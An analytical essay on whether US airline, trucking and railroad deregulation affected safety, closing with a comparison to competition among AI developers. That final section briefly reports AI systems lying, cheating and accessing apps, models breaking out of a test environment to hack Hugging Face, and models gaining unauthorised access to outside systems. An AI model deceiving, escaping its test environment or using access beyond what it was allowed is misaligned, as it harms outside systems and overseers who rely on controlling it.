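Deregulation therefore reduced intercity driving by about 2.2 percent from 1978 to 1988, a total of 104 billion car miles. Cheaper fares account for nearly three quarters of the reduction and more frequent flights for the rest.

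Driving the avoided miles would have killed about 275 people a year at the average death rate for all roads, or about 400 at the rate for rural roads, which was roughly 50 percent higher. Bylow and Savage reduced both figures by 24.1 percent because airline passengers tend to be safer drivers than average. That left between 205 and 307 deaths avoided a year.

Some of these steps are weaker than others. Neither the effect of deregulation on the number of flights nor the effect of flights on driving was statistically significant, and the fare reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level. Errors in the driving model also appear to carry over from one year to the next, which can make results look more precise than they are. Bylow and Savage reduced this problem by analysing year-to-year changes instead, and found almost the same response to fares.

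The estimate also oversimplifies the timing. It treats deregulation as a single drop in fares beginning in 1978, and so counts almost 300 deaths as prevented that year (before adjusting for safer drivers), even though President Carter did not sign the Act until late October. It also leaves out the extra driving to and from airports by people who took new trips.

### How much of the new air travel came from cars?

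The Heritage Foundation and McKenzie made simpler estimates by assuming that some share of the air travel that deregulation added had replaced driving. The Heritage Foundation assumed 10 percent. McKenzie used the FAA's figure of 5 percent, which the agency based on advice from airline industry experts. Bylow and Savage's result implies a share of 35 to 50 percent. At two people per car, the driving they thought deregulation prevented in 1986 comes to about 21 billion passenger miles, while deregulation may have added 41 to 58 billion passenger miles of air travel.

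| Estimate | Share of added air travel that came from cars | Road deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and Warner | Over 100% (implied) | Just under 1,700 |
| Bylow and Savage | 35–50% (implied) | 205–307 |
| Heritage Foundation | 10% (assumed) | Over 200 |
| McKenzie, with FAA figures | 5% (assumed) | 27 |

The Heritage figure is high for such a small share because it is based on an assumed 35 lives saved for every billion passenger miles moved from car to plane, nearly three times what Savage's death rates imply. With his rates, the same calculation gives about 73 lives.

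### Who stopped driving, and on which roads

The number of lives saved also depends on which drivers switched to flying. The 24.1 percent adjustment comes from *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?* by Evans, Frick and Schwing (1990). They objected to the usual comparison of average death rates because airline passengers are mostly between 30 and 50, while the most dangerous drivers are under 25. They calculated that a sober 40-year-old wearing a seat belt in a heavy car was slightly less likely to die driving 600 miles on rural interstates than flying the same distance. A drunk 18-year-old man without a seat belt in a light car had more than 1,000 times that driver's risk.

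Deregulation would have saved few lives if only very careful drivers had switched to planes. Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991) replied in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving* by measuring the danger of flying per flight instead of per mile. They found that flying was always safer than driving for average and high-risk drivers. *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), by two of the same researchers, updated the comparison with data for 1992–2001. It found that driving, even on rural interstates, was riskier than a nonstop flight for any trip of more than about 11 miles, and 65 times as risky over about 720 miles, the length of an average nonstop flight.

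People who began to fly because fares fell may also have differed from existing passengers. McKenzie and Lee (1990), in *Ending the Free Airplane Rides of Infants*, note that families who choose between driving and flying based on price may have lower incomes and older, lighter cars. If so, Bylow and Savage reduced their estimate too much.

The type of road could matter more. Evans and colleagues argue that people who drive instead of flying travel on rural interstates, which are the safest roads. Bylow and Savage's upper figure uses the death rate for all rural roads, including undivided ones, where deaths are much more common. If most of the avoided driving would have been on interstates, even 205 could be too high.

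### What travellers did after September 2001

The attacks of September 2001 offer a rough test of whether Americans treat driving as a substitute for flying. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) reports that air travel in the last three months of 2001 was 12 to 20 percent lower than a year earlier. Driving on rural interstates had been growing by 1 percent a year, but in those months it was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier. The extra driving faded after about 12 months. Gigerenzer estimates that about 1,595 more people than usual died on the roads during those 12 months.

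Other researchers dispute this. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports that a team led by Su found that total driving had grown no faster than its long-run average of about 2.9 percent. Su's team found more road deaths only in the Northeast and suggested that stress made people there drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, replied by comparing regions. They found that deaths rose most where driving rose most, and that driving rose mainly where people had more opportunity to drive. This pattern is better evidence than the national totals that people drove instead of flying, because stress alone would not produce it.

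By a rough estimate, about 28 percent of the lost air travel moved to the roads. The American Scientist article's data imply about 400 billion passenger miles a year on ten major airlines and 214 billion miles a year by cars and light trucks on rural interstates. The estimate assumes that air travel fell by 16 percent for three months, that interstate driving rose by an extra 4.2 percent, and that each car carried two people. If the same share of the air travel that deregulation added would otherwise have gone by car, deregulation prevented about 110 to 160 road deaths in 1986, after adjusting for safer drivers.

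That is lower than Bylow and Savage's range but far above McKenzie's 27. It might still be too high, because people who are afraid to fly have a stronger reason to drive than people who find the fare too expensive and can stay at home.

### The extra deaths in the air

Savage weighed the lives saved on the road against three ways deregulation might have caused deaths in the air. For the two that involve large airlines, he multiplied the number of affected flights by the extra risk and by large airlines' average death rate in 1992–96, which was 17.7 per million departures.

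| Possible harm | Calculation | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | 145,000 departures × 17.7 per million × 50% extra risk | 1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | 960,000 departures × 17.7 per million × 14.8% extra risk | 2.5 |
| Commuter planes in place of jets | Passengers moved × difference in death rates | 5.2 to 8 |
| Total | | 9 to 12 |

The 50 percent figure for new airlines comes from their rate of accidents and incidents in 1991–95. Savage assumed that deaths would be higher by the same proportion. The ValuJet crash alone killed 110 people. Averaged over 1992–96, that is 22 deaths a year, many times his estimate of 1.3. One crash is a poor guide to a group's normal risk, but it shows how uncertain his estimate is.

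Savage estimated that airlines' financial trouble caused 2.5 deaths a year, based on the 12 percent of departures on airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy. He assumed that these airlines' profit margins were two standard deviations below average and that Rose's link between profits and accidents also applied to deaths. He attributed all of the financial trouble to deregulation, although recessions and fuel prices caused some of it. But Rose's estimate for fatal accidents was about three times as large as her estimate for all accidents, and using it would raise the figure to about 8 deaths a year.

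The commuter estimate depends on how many passengers would otherwise have flown on jets. Savage got the lower figure by assuming that this number stayed at its early-1980s level of 8.5 million a year. He got the higher one by assuming that commuter airlines would have kept their mid-1970s market share without the Act, so that deregulation had moved about 20 million passengers a year to them by the 1990s. Both figures are probably too high, because he used the average death rate for commuter airlines, and the ones that replaced jets were mostly large and safer than average.

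Subtracting these deaths from Bylow and Savage's range gives a net saving of 193 to 298 lives a year. Raising the figures to 22 for new airlines and 8 for financial trouble would bring the total in the air to no more than 38 and still leave a net saving of well over 150. Errors in the air estimates therefore matter much less than errors in the road estimate.

### How far the balance could shift

The road estimate depends heavily on how much of the fall in fares deregulation caused. Bylow and Savage's figure of 8.6 percent is close to Morrison and Winston's estimate of about 10 percent from 1983 data. McKenzie and Lee cite a later Morrison and Winston estimate of 18 percent. At the other extreme, fares might have fallen just as far if the CAB had survived. The table puts each of these possibilities into Bylow and Savage's model and changes nothing else.

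| Fare reduction due to deregulation | Road deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|
| None | 55–85 |
| 8.6 percent | 205–307 |
| 18 percent | 385–575 |

The first row still shows lives saved because the model also includes the effect of more frequent flights. But that effect is statistically weak, so deregulation may have saved very few lives on the roads if it did not lower fares.

Savage's total also leaves out deaths on trips that people would not have taken without deregulation. More flying exposes more people to the risk of a crash, even if each flight is as safe as before. Deregulation may have added 41 to 58 billion passenger miles in 1986. At 0.27 deaths per billion passenger miles, that would mean another 11 to 16 deaths a year, which is as large as the harm Savage counted, though the added passengers also got trips they wanted.

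With all these deaths included, deregulation would have saved lives on balance if more than about 6 percent of the added air travel replaced driving. Without the new trips, the threshold would be about 3 percent. The FAA's assumption of 5 percent falls between the two, while the other evidence suggests a share several times higher. Deregulation therefore probably saved lives on balance, but the number is very uncertain.

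### Do lives saved on the road excuse deaths in the air?

Savage argues that the extra air deaths would not make deregulation a mistake, even without counting the lives saved on the road. He values those deaths at up to $48 million a year, compared with economic benefits of about $22 billion. This may justify ending control of fares, but not tolerating unsafe airlines. A passenger who dies because of poor maintenance gains nothing from a stranger's decision to fly instead of drive. The government could have kept the lower fares and inspected weak airlines more closely.

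The two aims conflict only when a safety measure makes flying so expensive that some people drive instead. Child seats are the standard example. In 1990 the government considered requiring parents to buy a seat for any child under two, which the FAA thought could raise a family of four's air travel costs by at least 21 percent. Researchers at the Department of Transportation found that the seats could have saved at most one infant since 1978. McKenzie and Lee estimated that the extra driving would kill almost five people a year. The FAA decided against the requirement in 2005 for the same reason.

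Better inspection costs each passenger much less. A 2020 Cato Institute article considers having the FAA take over all the aircraft certification work then done by Boeing employees, at a cost of $1.8 billion a year. If passengers paid, fares would rise by 1.9 percent and the extra driving would kill 46 people a year. At that rate, spending another $100 million a year on inspection would lead to two or three road deaths a year. The spending would save lives on balance if it prevented even half of the 9 to 12 air deaths that Savage estimated.

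Longer travel times, like higher fares, can lead people to drive instead of fly. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that airport security costs and delays after 2001 led to 500 more road deaths a year because people drove instead of taking short flights. Delays at crowded hubs could likewise have cancelled some of the safety benefit of cheaper fares.

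### The balance today

Roads have become much safer since the 1980s, so each mile of driving avoided now saves fewer lives. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a press release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, describes the death rate for the first half of 2026 as the second lowest in US history. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) puts that rate at 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, compared with 2.46 in 1988. Assuming average drivers, the 11 billion car miles that deregulation supposedly prevented in 1988 would have led to about 270 road deaths at that year's rate, but would lead to about 110 at the 2026 rate.

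Flying has become safer too. The Cato Institute article gives 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles by air and 7.28 by car. Driving is now about 100 times as dangerous per mile as flying, up from almost 50 times in the late 1980s. But because driving is also safer than it was, moving a billion passenger miles from road to air now saves about seven lives, down from 12 or 13.

People also travel much more than they did, which has the opposite effect. Using a 2012 estimate of how driving responds to air fares, the article calculates that a 10 percent rise in fares would add 33 billion passenger miles of driving and 240 road deaths a year. Reversing the 8.6 percent fare reduction that Bylow and Savage credited to deregulation would require fares to rise by about 9.4 percent, adding about 225 road deaths a year. But the article applies this response to all road travel, including commuting and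 shopping trips that no flight could replace, so the figure may be too high.

Current fares depend partly on competition from low-cost carriers. *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that established airlines cut fares by an average of 30 percent when Southwest entered a route or threatened to. In Bylow and Savage's model, a cut of that size would reduce competing car travel by about 6 percent. The 30 percent figure applies only to those routes, so it does not measure how much the 1978 Act lowers fares across the country today.

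## Trucking and railroad deregulation in 1980

Two years after the airline Act, Congress loosened its economic regulation of trucking and railroads. These industries help test the arguments about airlines because similar policies had opposite financial effects. Competition reduced trucking companies' profits, as critics feared it would reduce airlines'. Railroads had been going bankrupt under regulation, and deregulation made them profitable again. If an industry's finances affect its safety, deregulation should have made trucks more dangerous and trains safer.

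### What the two Acts freed

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had regulated railroads since 1887 and trucking since 1935. It kept most new companies out of trucking and let existing ones set rates jointly, subject to its approval. Railroads had to publish standard rates, serve any customer who would pay them, and keep running many unprofitable branch lines.

The Motor Carrier Act took effect on 1 July 1980 and removed most limits on who could enter interstate trucking. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*, the Act let companies raise or lower rates by 10 percent a year without approval, and required the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to eliminate rules that made trucks take roundabout routes. The Act also left the ICC considerable discretion, which its commissioners used to deregulate further. As with airlines, the change had begun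 before the Act. Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation* says that several commissioners were arguing for more competition by the end of 1976. Trucking within individual states was not fully deregulated until 1995.

President Carter signed the Staggers Rail Act on 14 October 1980. Railroads could now make private contracts with customers and more easily sell loss-making lines to small companies. The ICC kept the power to review prices for shipping goods such as coal, which often had no practical alternative to rail.

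Neither Act ended safety regulation. Truck drivers still had to obey federal limits on their working hours. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which had gained broad powers over railroad safety in 1970, still set engineering standards and a maximum speed for each of six classes of track. But Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, points out that limits on entry to trucking had also served as an informal safety control. Once those limits were gone, the government had to write explicit rules to replace them.

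### More trucking companies, lower pay

Critics argue that easier entry into trucking lowers freight rates, that lower rates reduce drivers' pay, and that drivers then work longer hours and crash more often. The early steps in this argument are well documented. Moses and Savage report that the number of trucking companies more than doubled. In contract trucking, real revenue per ton-mile fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1977 to 1980 and by 4 percent a year from 1980 to 1984. The average operating margin of the 20 largest companies shrank from 6.0 percent in 1980 to 3.6 percent in 1985.

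Drivers' real wages rose by half a percent a year in the 1970s, then fell by 3 percent a year from 1980 to 1985, or about 14 percent in total.

Most long-distance drivers earn a fixed amount per mile and have no legal right to overtime pay. *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002), a report for the federal government, used a late-1990s survey of drivers to estimate how many hours they would work at different pay rates.

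| Pay per mile | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|
| 20.0 cents | 48.9 |
| 25.0 cents | 60.1 |
| 31.4 cents | 65.1 |
| 37.8 cents | 59.9 |
| 42.1 cents | 50.6 |

Above 31.4 cents, drivers work fewer hours as their pay rises because they can afford to. A cut from 42.1 to 31.4 cents would add more than 14 hours to the working week, as the critics' argument requires. But a further cut to 25 cents would shorten the week by five hours, because extra work would pay less. Lower pay would therefore have lengthened hours mainly for drivers who started near the top of the pay scale, as many union members probably did. Belzer and colleagues add that the curve reflects what employers demand as well as what drivers want.

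### Did trucks become more dangerous?

*Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation* (Corsi, 2012) reports that the fatal crash rate for trucks fell 77 percent, from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. Much of this decline came from better cars, more use of seat belts and less drunk driving, which made the roads safer for everyone. But Savage found that the fatal crash rate fell faster for large trucks than for all vehicles.

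Congress also tightened truck safety rules soon after deregulation, with major laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986. These raised vehicle standards and introduced a national commercial driver's licence. Drivers could previously hold licences from several states, so losing one did not keep them off the road. Federal money paid for safety audits and a nearly tenfold increase in roadside inspections. A comparison of crash rates before and after 1980 therefore measures the combined effect of deregulation and stricter safety rules.

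These laws had less effect on the earliest figures, but still had some. Fatal accidents per truck mile fell by about 15 percent between 1978 and 1983–85. Accidents with property damage fell by about 30 percent per mile from 1978 to 1985, after adjusting for inflation, which pushed more minor accidents over the $2,000 reporting threshold. A lawyer for a truckers' association provided these figures. Companies reported their own property damage, but they could not easily have hidden deaths.

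Deregulation may have made trucking safer by freeing trucks from prescribed routes, which led many to move to interstate highways. Moses and Savage cite a study in which rural roads other than interstates accounted for 37 percent of truck travel but 54 percent of truck deaths, so a mile on those roads was about twice as deadly as a mile elsewhere. In *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, Traynor and McCarthy (1991) argued that earlier research had looked only at the pressure on companies' safety spending. They used accident data to estimate a model that also included changes in routes and total mileage, and concluded that deregulation did not make the highways less safe and may have made them safer.

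### Which trucking companies crashed more

Average accident rates conceal differences among trucking companies that resemble those among airlines. In a paper from the Northwestern conference, published in Moses and Savage's 1989 book, Corsi and Fanara compared trucking companies by age. In 1985, companies founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million miles, 47 percent more than the 0.167 for those founded in 1980–81. Corsi and Fanara saw this as evidence that companies learn, but some of the gap may exist because dangerous companies closed before their fifth year. They also found no significant link between new companies' accidents and the safety violations that might have caused them.

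Another paper at the conference, by Garland Chow, found that trucking companies close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety. A study by Bruning found that a 10 percent improvement in a company's return on investment was associated with 3 percent fewer accidents, although Moses and Savage thought the study had statistical weaknesses. In 1991 GAO found the highest accident rates among the financially weakest companies. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* (Ryley and Belzer, 2024) reports that the Department of Transportation rejected GAO's findings.

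Drivers interviewed for the conference tended to agree that economic pressure made them drive less safely than before 1980. But they were recalling events from more than six years earlier, after their wages had fallen, and a 1970 survey had found similar pressure under regulation. The evidence for trucking is mixed in the same way as the evidence for airlines. New and struggling companies were often more dangerous, but they were too few, or the difference was too small, to raise the industry's fatal accident rate.

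### Does higher pay prevent crashes?

Michael Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, has done much of the research on truckers' pay and safety. The 2002 report he led contains three separate tests.

One study compared more than 100 companies in 1998 and found that those whose total compensation was 10 percent higher had 9.2 percent fewer crashes. Another study used a survey of drivers at truck stops in the Midwest. It estimated that raising the average driver's pay by 10 percent, from 29.5 to about 32.4 cents a mile, would cut the chance of a crash in a year from 13.8 to 10.9 percent. Shorter hours cannot explain this result, because the study's curve shows that hours barely change between those two rates. Better-paid drivers may simply be better drivers. The effect of pay was statistically significant, but the model as a whole was not.

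The most detailed test of the link between driver pay and crashes followed 11,540 drivers at J.B. Hunt, a very large trucking company, for 13 months before and 13 months after a major pay rise. The raise averaged 38 percent for drivers who received it. At the average pay rate, a 10 percent higher starting rate was associated with a 34 percent lower chance of a crash, and each 10 percent raise was associated with a further 6 percent reduction.

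But J.B. Hunt also changed whom it employed. It had usually hired and trained beginners, but now it attracted experienced drivers and said that it kept only the safest of its existing ones. The average age of its drivers rose from 38.0 to 41.6. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review requested by Congress, notes that crashes fell by about half after the raise. It could not determine whether the same people drove more carefully because they were paid more, or whether the fall came from experience and better hiring. Belzer and colleagues reply that the distinction may not matter for public policy, because the roads become safer either way. This is true for one company, but if every company raised pay, they could not all hire the same experienced drivers. The industry would have to attract better recruits or keep its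 drivers longer.

Later results are mixed. *Compensation and crash incidence* (Ryley and Belzer, 2023) used 2018 data to repeat the comparison between companies. Most kinds of compensation were again associated with fewer crashes, but above-average pay rates were associated with more. A year later, Ryley and Belzer compared truckers' pay with median household income in each county. Companies based where truckers earned more relative to local households had fewer crashes, but this ratio can also be high because those households are poor.

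The National Academies were not persuaded by the evidence that pay affects fatigue and crashes. Nobody has randomly assigned drivers to different pay, and nearly all long-distance drivers in the United States earn by the mile or by the load, so there are few others to compare them with. Companies that pay well might also be safer because they are better managed. The evidence that tired drivers make more dangerous mistakes is much stronger. The critics' claim that lower pay leads to fatigue and crashes is therefore plausible but unproved. All the pay studies use data from long after 1980, so none directly measures the effect of deregulation.

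### Railroads: more money, better track

Railroad safety worsened in the years before deregulation. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, says railroads' return on investment fell from an average of 4.1 percent in the 1940s to 2 percent by the 1970s. Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt. Railroads saved money by neglecting their track while running heavier freight cars over it, and rails broke more often. Railroad workers' death rate had fallen for decades, but by the early 1970s it was about 30 percent higher than in 1960. Accidents caused by defective track rose by two thirds from 1975 to 1978.

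All this happened under strict economic regulation, and much of it after Congress strengthened safety regulation in 1970. It is the clearest evidence from the three industries that a shortage of money can make transport more dangerous. But it also shows that a company protected from competition can still lack money to spend on safety.

The Staggers Act let railroads compete for traffic and drop lines that lost money. They earned more even as their rates fell. Americans for Tax Reform (2025), an anti-regulation group, puts the drop at more than 40 percent after inflation. From 1982 the large railroads spent much more on each mile of track. By the early 2000s, they had about a quarter as many collisions and derailments per train mile as at the 1978 peak, according to Savage, and track-caused accidents had fallen by a similar proportion.

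The timing does not fit perfectly, because accidents began to fall after 1978, before the Staggers Act and several years before track spending increased. The FRA had started inspecting much more track at about the time the decline began. When railroads told Congress in 1995 that their better finances had made track safer, regulators answered that the money had only allowed railroads to respond to the FRA's demands. Savage says that track spending and inspections rose so closely together that their effects are hard to separate statistically.

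Less switching also made railroads safer. Switching means sorting cars into trains in yards, which leads to many low-speed collisions and derailments. Savage's *The Economics of Railroad Safety* reports that switching fell from about 30 percent of train miles in the mid-1970s to 13 percent in 1996, when yards and sidings still accounted for 60 percent of collisions and derailments. At 1996 accident rates per mile for switching and for other running, this change alone would have cut the overall accident rate by about 40 percent. The rate actually fell by about 75 percent, so better track, equipment or inspection must also have contributed. Deregulation contributed to the drop in switching by making it easier to run trains that carry one cargo straight to one customer.

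Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin tried to separate the effects of economic deregulation on railroad safety from those of safety regulation. They measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in federal rules from 1975 to 2013. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a summary from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, where both worked, reports that accidents on the largest freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013. Ellig and McLaughlin credited the Staggers Act with about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate and found that safety rules had helped mostly before 1980.

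That percentage is probably too precise. A word count measures how much regulation exists on paper, not how often inspectors visit or what they make railroads repair. The study also treats deregulation as a change that starts in 1980 and grows over time, so its estimate of the Act's effect could include other improvements from the same period. The study is good evidence that accidents fell sharply after deregulation, but weaker evidence that inspection did little.

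### Smaller crews, longer trains and East Palestine

Rail unions argue that railroads now use their freedom to cut costs at the expense of safety, with fewer workers and longer trains. In *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, Savage (2004) recalls similar warnings when railroads removed firemen from diesel locomotives and cabooses from the ends of trains. He thinks those changes probably made workers safer overall because they took people out of vulnerable positions, but that does not show that every later cut was safe.

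The evidence about train length is better. Peter Madsen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that replacing two 50-car trains with one 100-car train raises the odds of a derailment by 11 percent, even though only one train runs.

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The NTSB found that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed. A trackside detector had recorded the bearing's rising temperature, but it was still below the level that required the crew to stop, and the next detector was about 20 miles away. Three days later, officials burned off vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion, but the NTSB concluded that the burn was unnecessary.

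Critics often cite the derailment in arguments about crews and train length, but the NTSB mentioned neither in its statement of probable cause, and the train had three people on board. The accident better supports the argument for more safety regulation, because no federal rule set the spacing of bearing detectors, and a profitable railroad had not installed enough to catch the failing bearing in time.

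### One test for all three industries

Savage's 2004 study applies the same method to trucking, railroads and airlines. He compared the rate at which each industry's workers were injured with the rate in manufacturing from 1973 to 2001. Using manufacturing as a benchmark removes the effects of recessions and of general improvements in workplace safety. His equation is:

ln(R this year ÷ R last year) = a + c × D

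- **R** is the industry's injury rate divided by the rate in manufacturing.
- **a** is roughly the yearly percentage change in R before deregulation.
- **c** is the change in that trend after deregulation, when **D** goes from 0 to 1.

A separate term, left out here, allows for a change in 1996 in how the government classified courier companies.

| Industry | Yearly change before deregulation | Yearly change after |
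|---|---|---|
| Railroads | +9.4% | −3.0% |
| Trucking | −0.9% | +0.4% |
| Airlines | +2.5% | +0.3% |

Only the change in the railroads' trend was statistically significant. The margin of error for the change was about 8 percentage points a year in trucking and 7 in aviation, so the study could have missed a fairly large deterioration in either industry. Crashes also cause only about 12 percent of serious injuries and illnesses among truck and rail workers, and 4 percent among airline workers. The results therefore reflect the risks of loading, lifting and maintenance work more than the danger to the public.

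### What the comparison implies for airlines

| | Airlines | Trucking | Railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits after deregulation | Slightly lower margins | Lower margins at the largest companies | Much better |
| Number of companies | Rose, then fell through failures and mergers | More than doubled | Major railroads fell from over 40 to 7 by 2003 |
| Inspection | Few companies, but complex work at many sites | Too many companies to watch closely, so partly roadside checks | Few large companies, with fixed track |
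| Who bears most of the harm from a crash | Passengers and crew | Other road users | The railroad itself, workers and sometimes neighbours |

Of the three industries, trucking should have been the hardest to keep safe. Its customers are not on board, and in 2018 crashes involving large trucks killed about 800 truck drivers and 4,800 other people. Ryley and Belzer note that a fatal truck crash costs far more on average than the insurance that trucking companies must carry, so victims or the public may bear part of the cost. A derailment damages a railroad's own track and equipment, and most railroads are large enough to pay claims. Norfolk Southern, for example, agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action over its derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. Airlines fall between the two, because a crash destroys an airline's own plane and kills its own customers, but bankruptcy can let it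 avoid paying part of what it owes.

After deregulation, trucking had falling profits, inexperienced new companies and weak safety incentives, but its fatal crash rate fell. Railroad safety deteriorated under economic regulation and recovered after it ended. Both cases count against the claim that price competition generally makes transport more dangerous, and favour the view that airline deregulation did not harm safety. The railroad case also supports part of the critics' theory, because a lack of money led railroads to neglect their track.

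The view that inspection decided the outcome is harder to judge. The government expanded inspection in all three industries, and Savage concludes that this can prevent a decline in safety despite the real problems that deregulation causes. But no industry is a clean example of deregulation without more inspection. The closest is the airlines in the early 1980s, when the FAA neglected much of its routine inspection and accidents still did not increase.

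Deregulation also moved some freight from trains to trucks. Savage reports that Kenneth Boyer estimated this shift caused between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year. The upper figure is similar to the number of road deaths that Bylow and Savage thought airline deregulation had prevented. Neither effect would appear in an industry's own accident rate.

Three cases are a weak basis for a general rule, and these three are not independent. Congress deregulated all three industries within two years, just before the same recession. Safer technology helped all three, so it could have hidden some harm from deregulation in each.

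## What the airline record suggests about competition among AI companies

AI companies resemble airlines much less than trucking companies and railroads do, but competition among them raises a similar fear. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete to release more capable models, the systems behind chatbots and automated assistants. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models within weeks. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A company can release models sooner if it tests them less, so critics fear that each company will cut its testing to keep up with the others, as Nance feared that cheap fares would push every airline to cut its standards.

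Airlines compete mainly on price, and lower fares do not make a crash any worse. AI companies, however, compete largely on what their models can do, and the same abilities can make a model more dangerous.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2020 Will Hunt wrote a report for the University of California, Berkeley, on whether competition was pushing the aviation industry to adopt AI recklessly. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found that it used AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but did not give it full control of a flight. Airlines had thin profit margins and good reasons to automate, but certification was slow, a disaster would be ruinously expensive, and companies were waiting for standards before going further. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and Gupta describes the result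 as "a gentle race to the top".

Hunt's findings come from companies that already needed a safety regulator's approval. The findings suggest that competition can be fairly harmless under strict certification, but not that it would be harmless among AI developers, who work without such certification. Hunt's report also predates today's general-purpose models. Gupta cites the heavy fines and lost contracts that followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reason for caution, but the prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes.

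*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) mentions aviation only in passing, as an industry whose customers cannot judge the safety of its software. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote it while working at OpenAI, explain how a race could start even if every company would prefer to be careful. The invented figures below show what one company gains in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
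|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 3 |

A company gains 2 by rushing, whatever its rival does. If both rush for that reason, each ends up with 3, when each could have had 6 if both had taken care. A penalty of more than 2 for rushing, whether from a regulator, a court or angry customers, would make care the better choice for both.

Trust can also matter. Askell and colleagues say a company should be careful if:

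p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

- **p** is the chance that the rival is careful.
- **a** and **b** are the company's gains from being careful when the rival is careful and when it rushes.
- **c** and **d** are its gains from rushing in the same two cases.

Suppose a company gained only 5, instead of 8, by rushing when its rival was careful. It would then do better by being careful, but only if it were at least two thirds sure that its rival would be careful too.

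Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers had raised the minimum standard of safety. They also acknowledged that being first may not be worth much in AI, which would give companies less reason to rush. Few laws dealt specifically with AI when they wrote, but that has begun to change.

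*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The article cites Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents as evidence that companies in financial distress make less safe products. This is weak evidence for a claim about AI, because Rose found the link mainly at smaller airlines and later studies disagree.

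Trout also describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric that could explain such a link. In the model, a company can fail because it earns too little or because an accident costs more than it can pay. The company spends too little on safety if low earnings are the bigger threat, but it may spend more than it needs to if an accident is. For an AI startup that is quickly using up its investors' money, low earnings are probably the bigger threat.

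Trout more usefully distinguishes everyday failures from catastrophes. Models sometimes output falsehoods presented as fact, customers notice, and a company that fixed this would win business. Competition therefore improves that kind of safety. Preventing a rare disaster gives a company no such advantage. Trout cites news stories about rushed tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence that companies neglect this work. The stories are suggestive but do not measure how common the problem is.

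Bankruptcy could make this neglect worse. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but many startups probably could not. These estimates use figures from 2025, and the largest startups have grown since. Trout doubts that money is the main problem, and does not expect the heads of OpenAI and xAI to act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

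### What airlines had that AI companies lack

When Congress let airlines compete freely, the FAA already certified airlines, aircraft and pilots, but AI companies began competing before any similar system existed. The US government reviews new models, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the process is voluntary and that its details are not public. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

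Much of the detail is therefore in rules that companies write for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It keeps the legal requirements separate from the company's own Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework whenever it likes, and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it.

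Aviation also has independent investigators and agreed ways to count accidents. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million finding the wreck on the ocean floor. They learned that ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had mistakenly held the plane in a stall. Bauranov credits a century of such learning for US airlines having no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years.

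The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI examined its own safeguards and concluded that those on its released models would have prevented the attack. That may be true, but after a plane crash the NTSB would investigate, so the public would not have to rely on the airline's account. According to Axios, every major AI developer has recently reported cyber incidents, including Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection.

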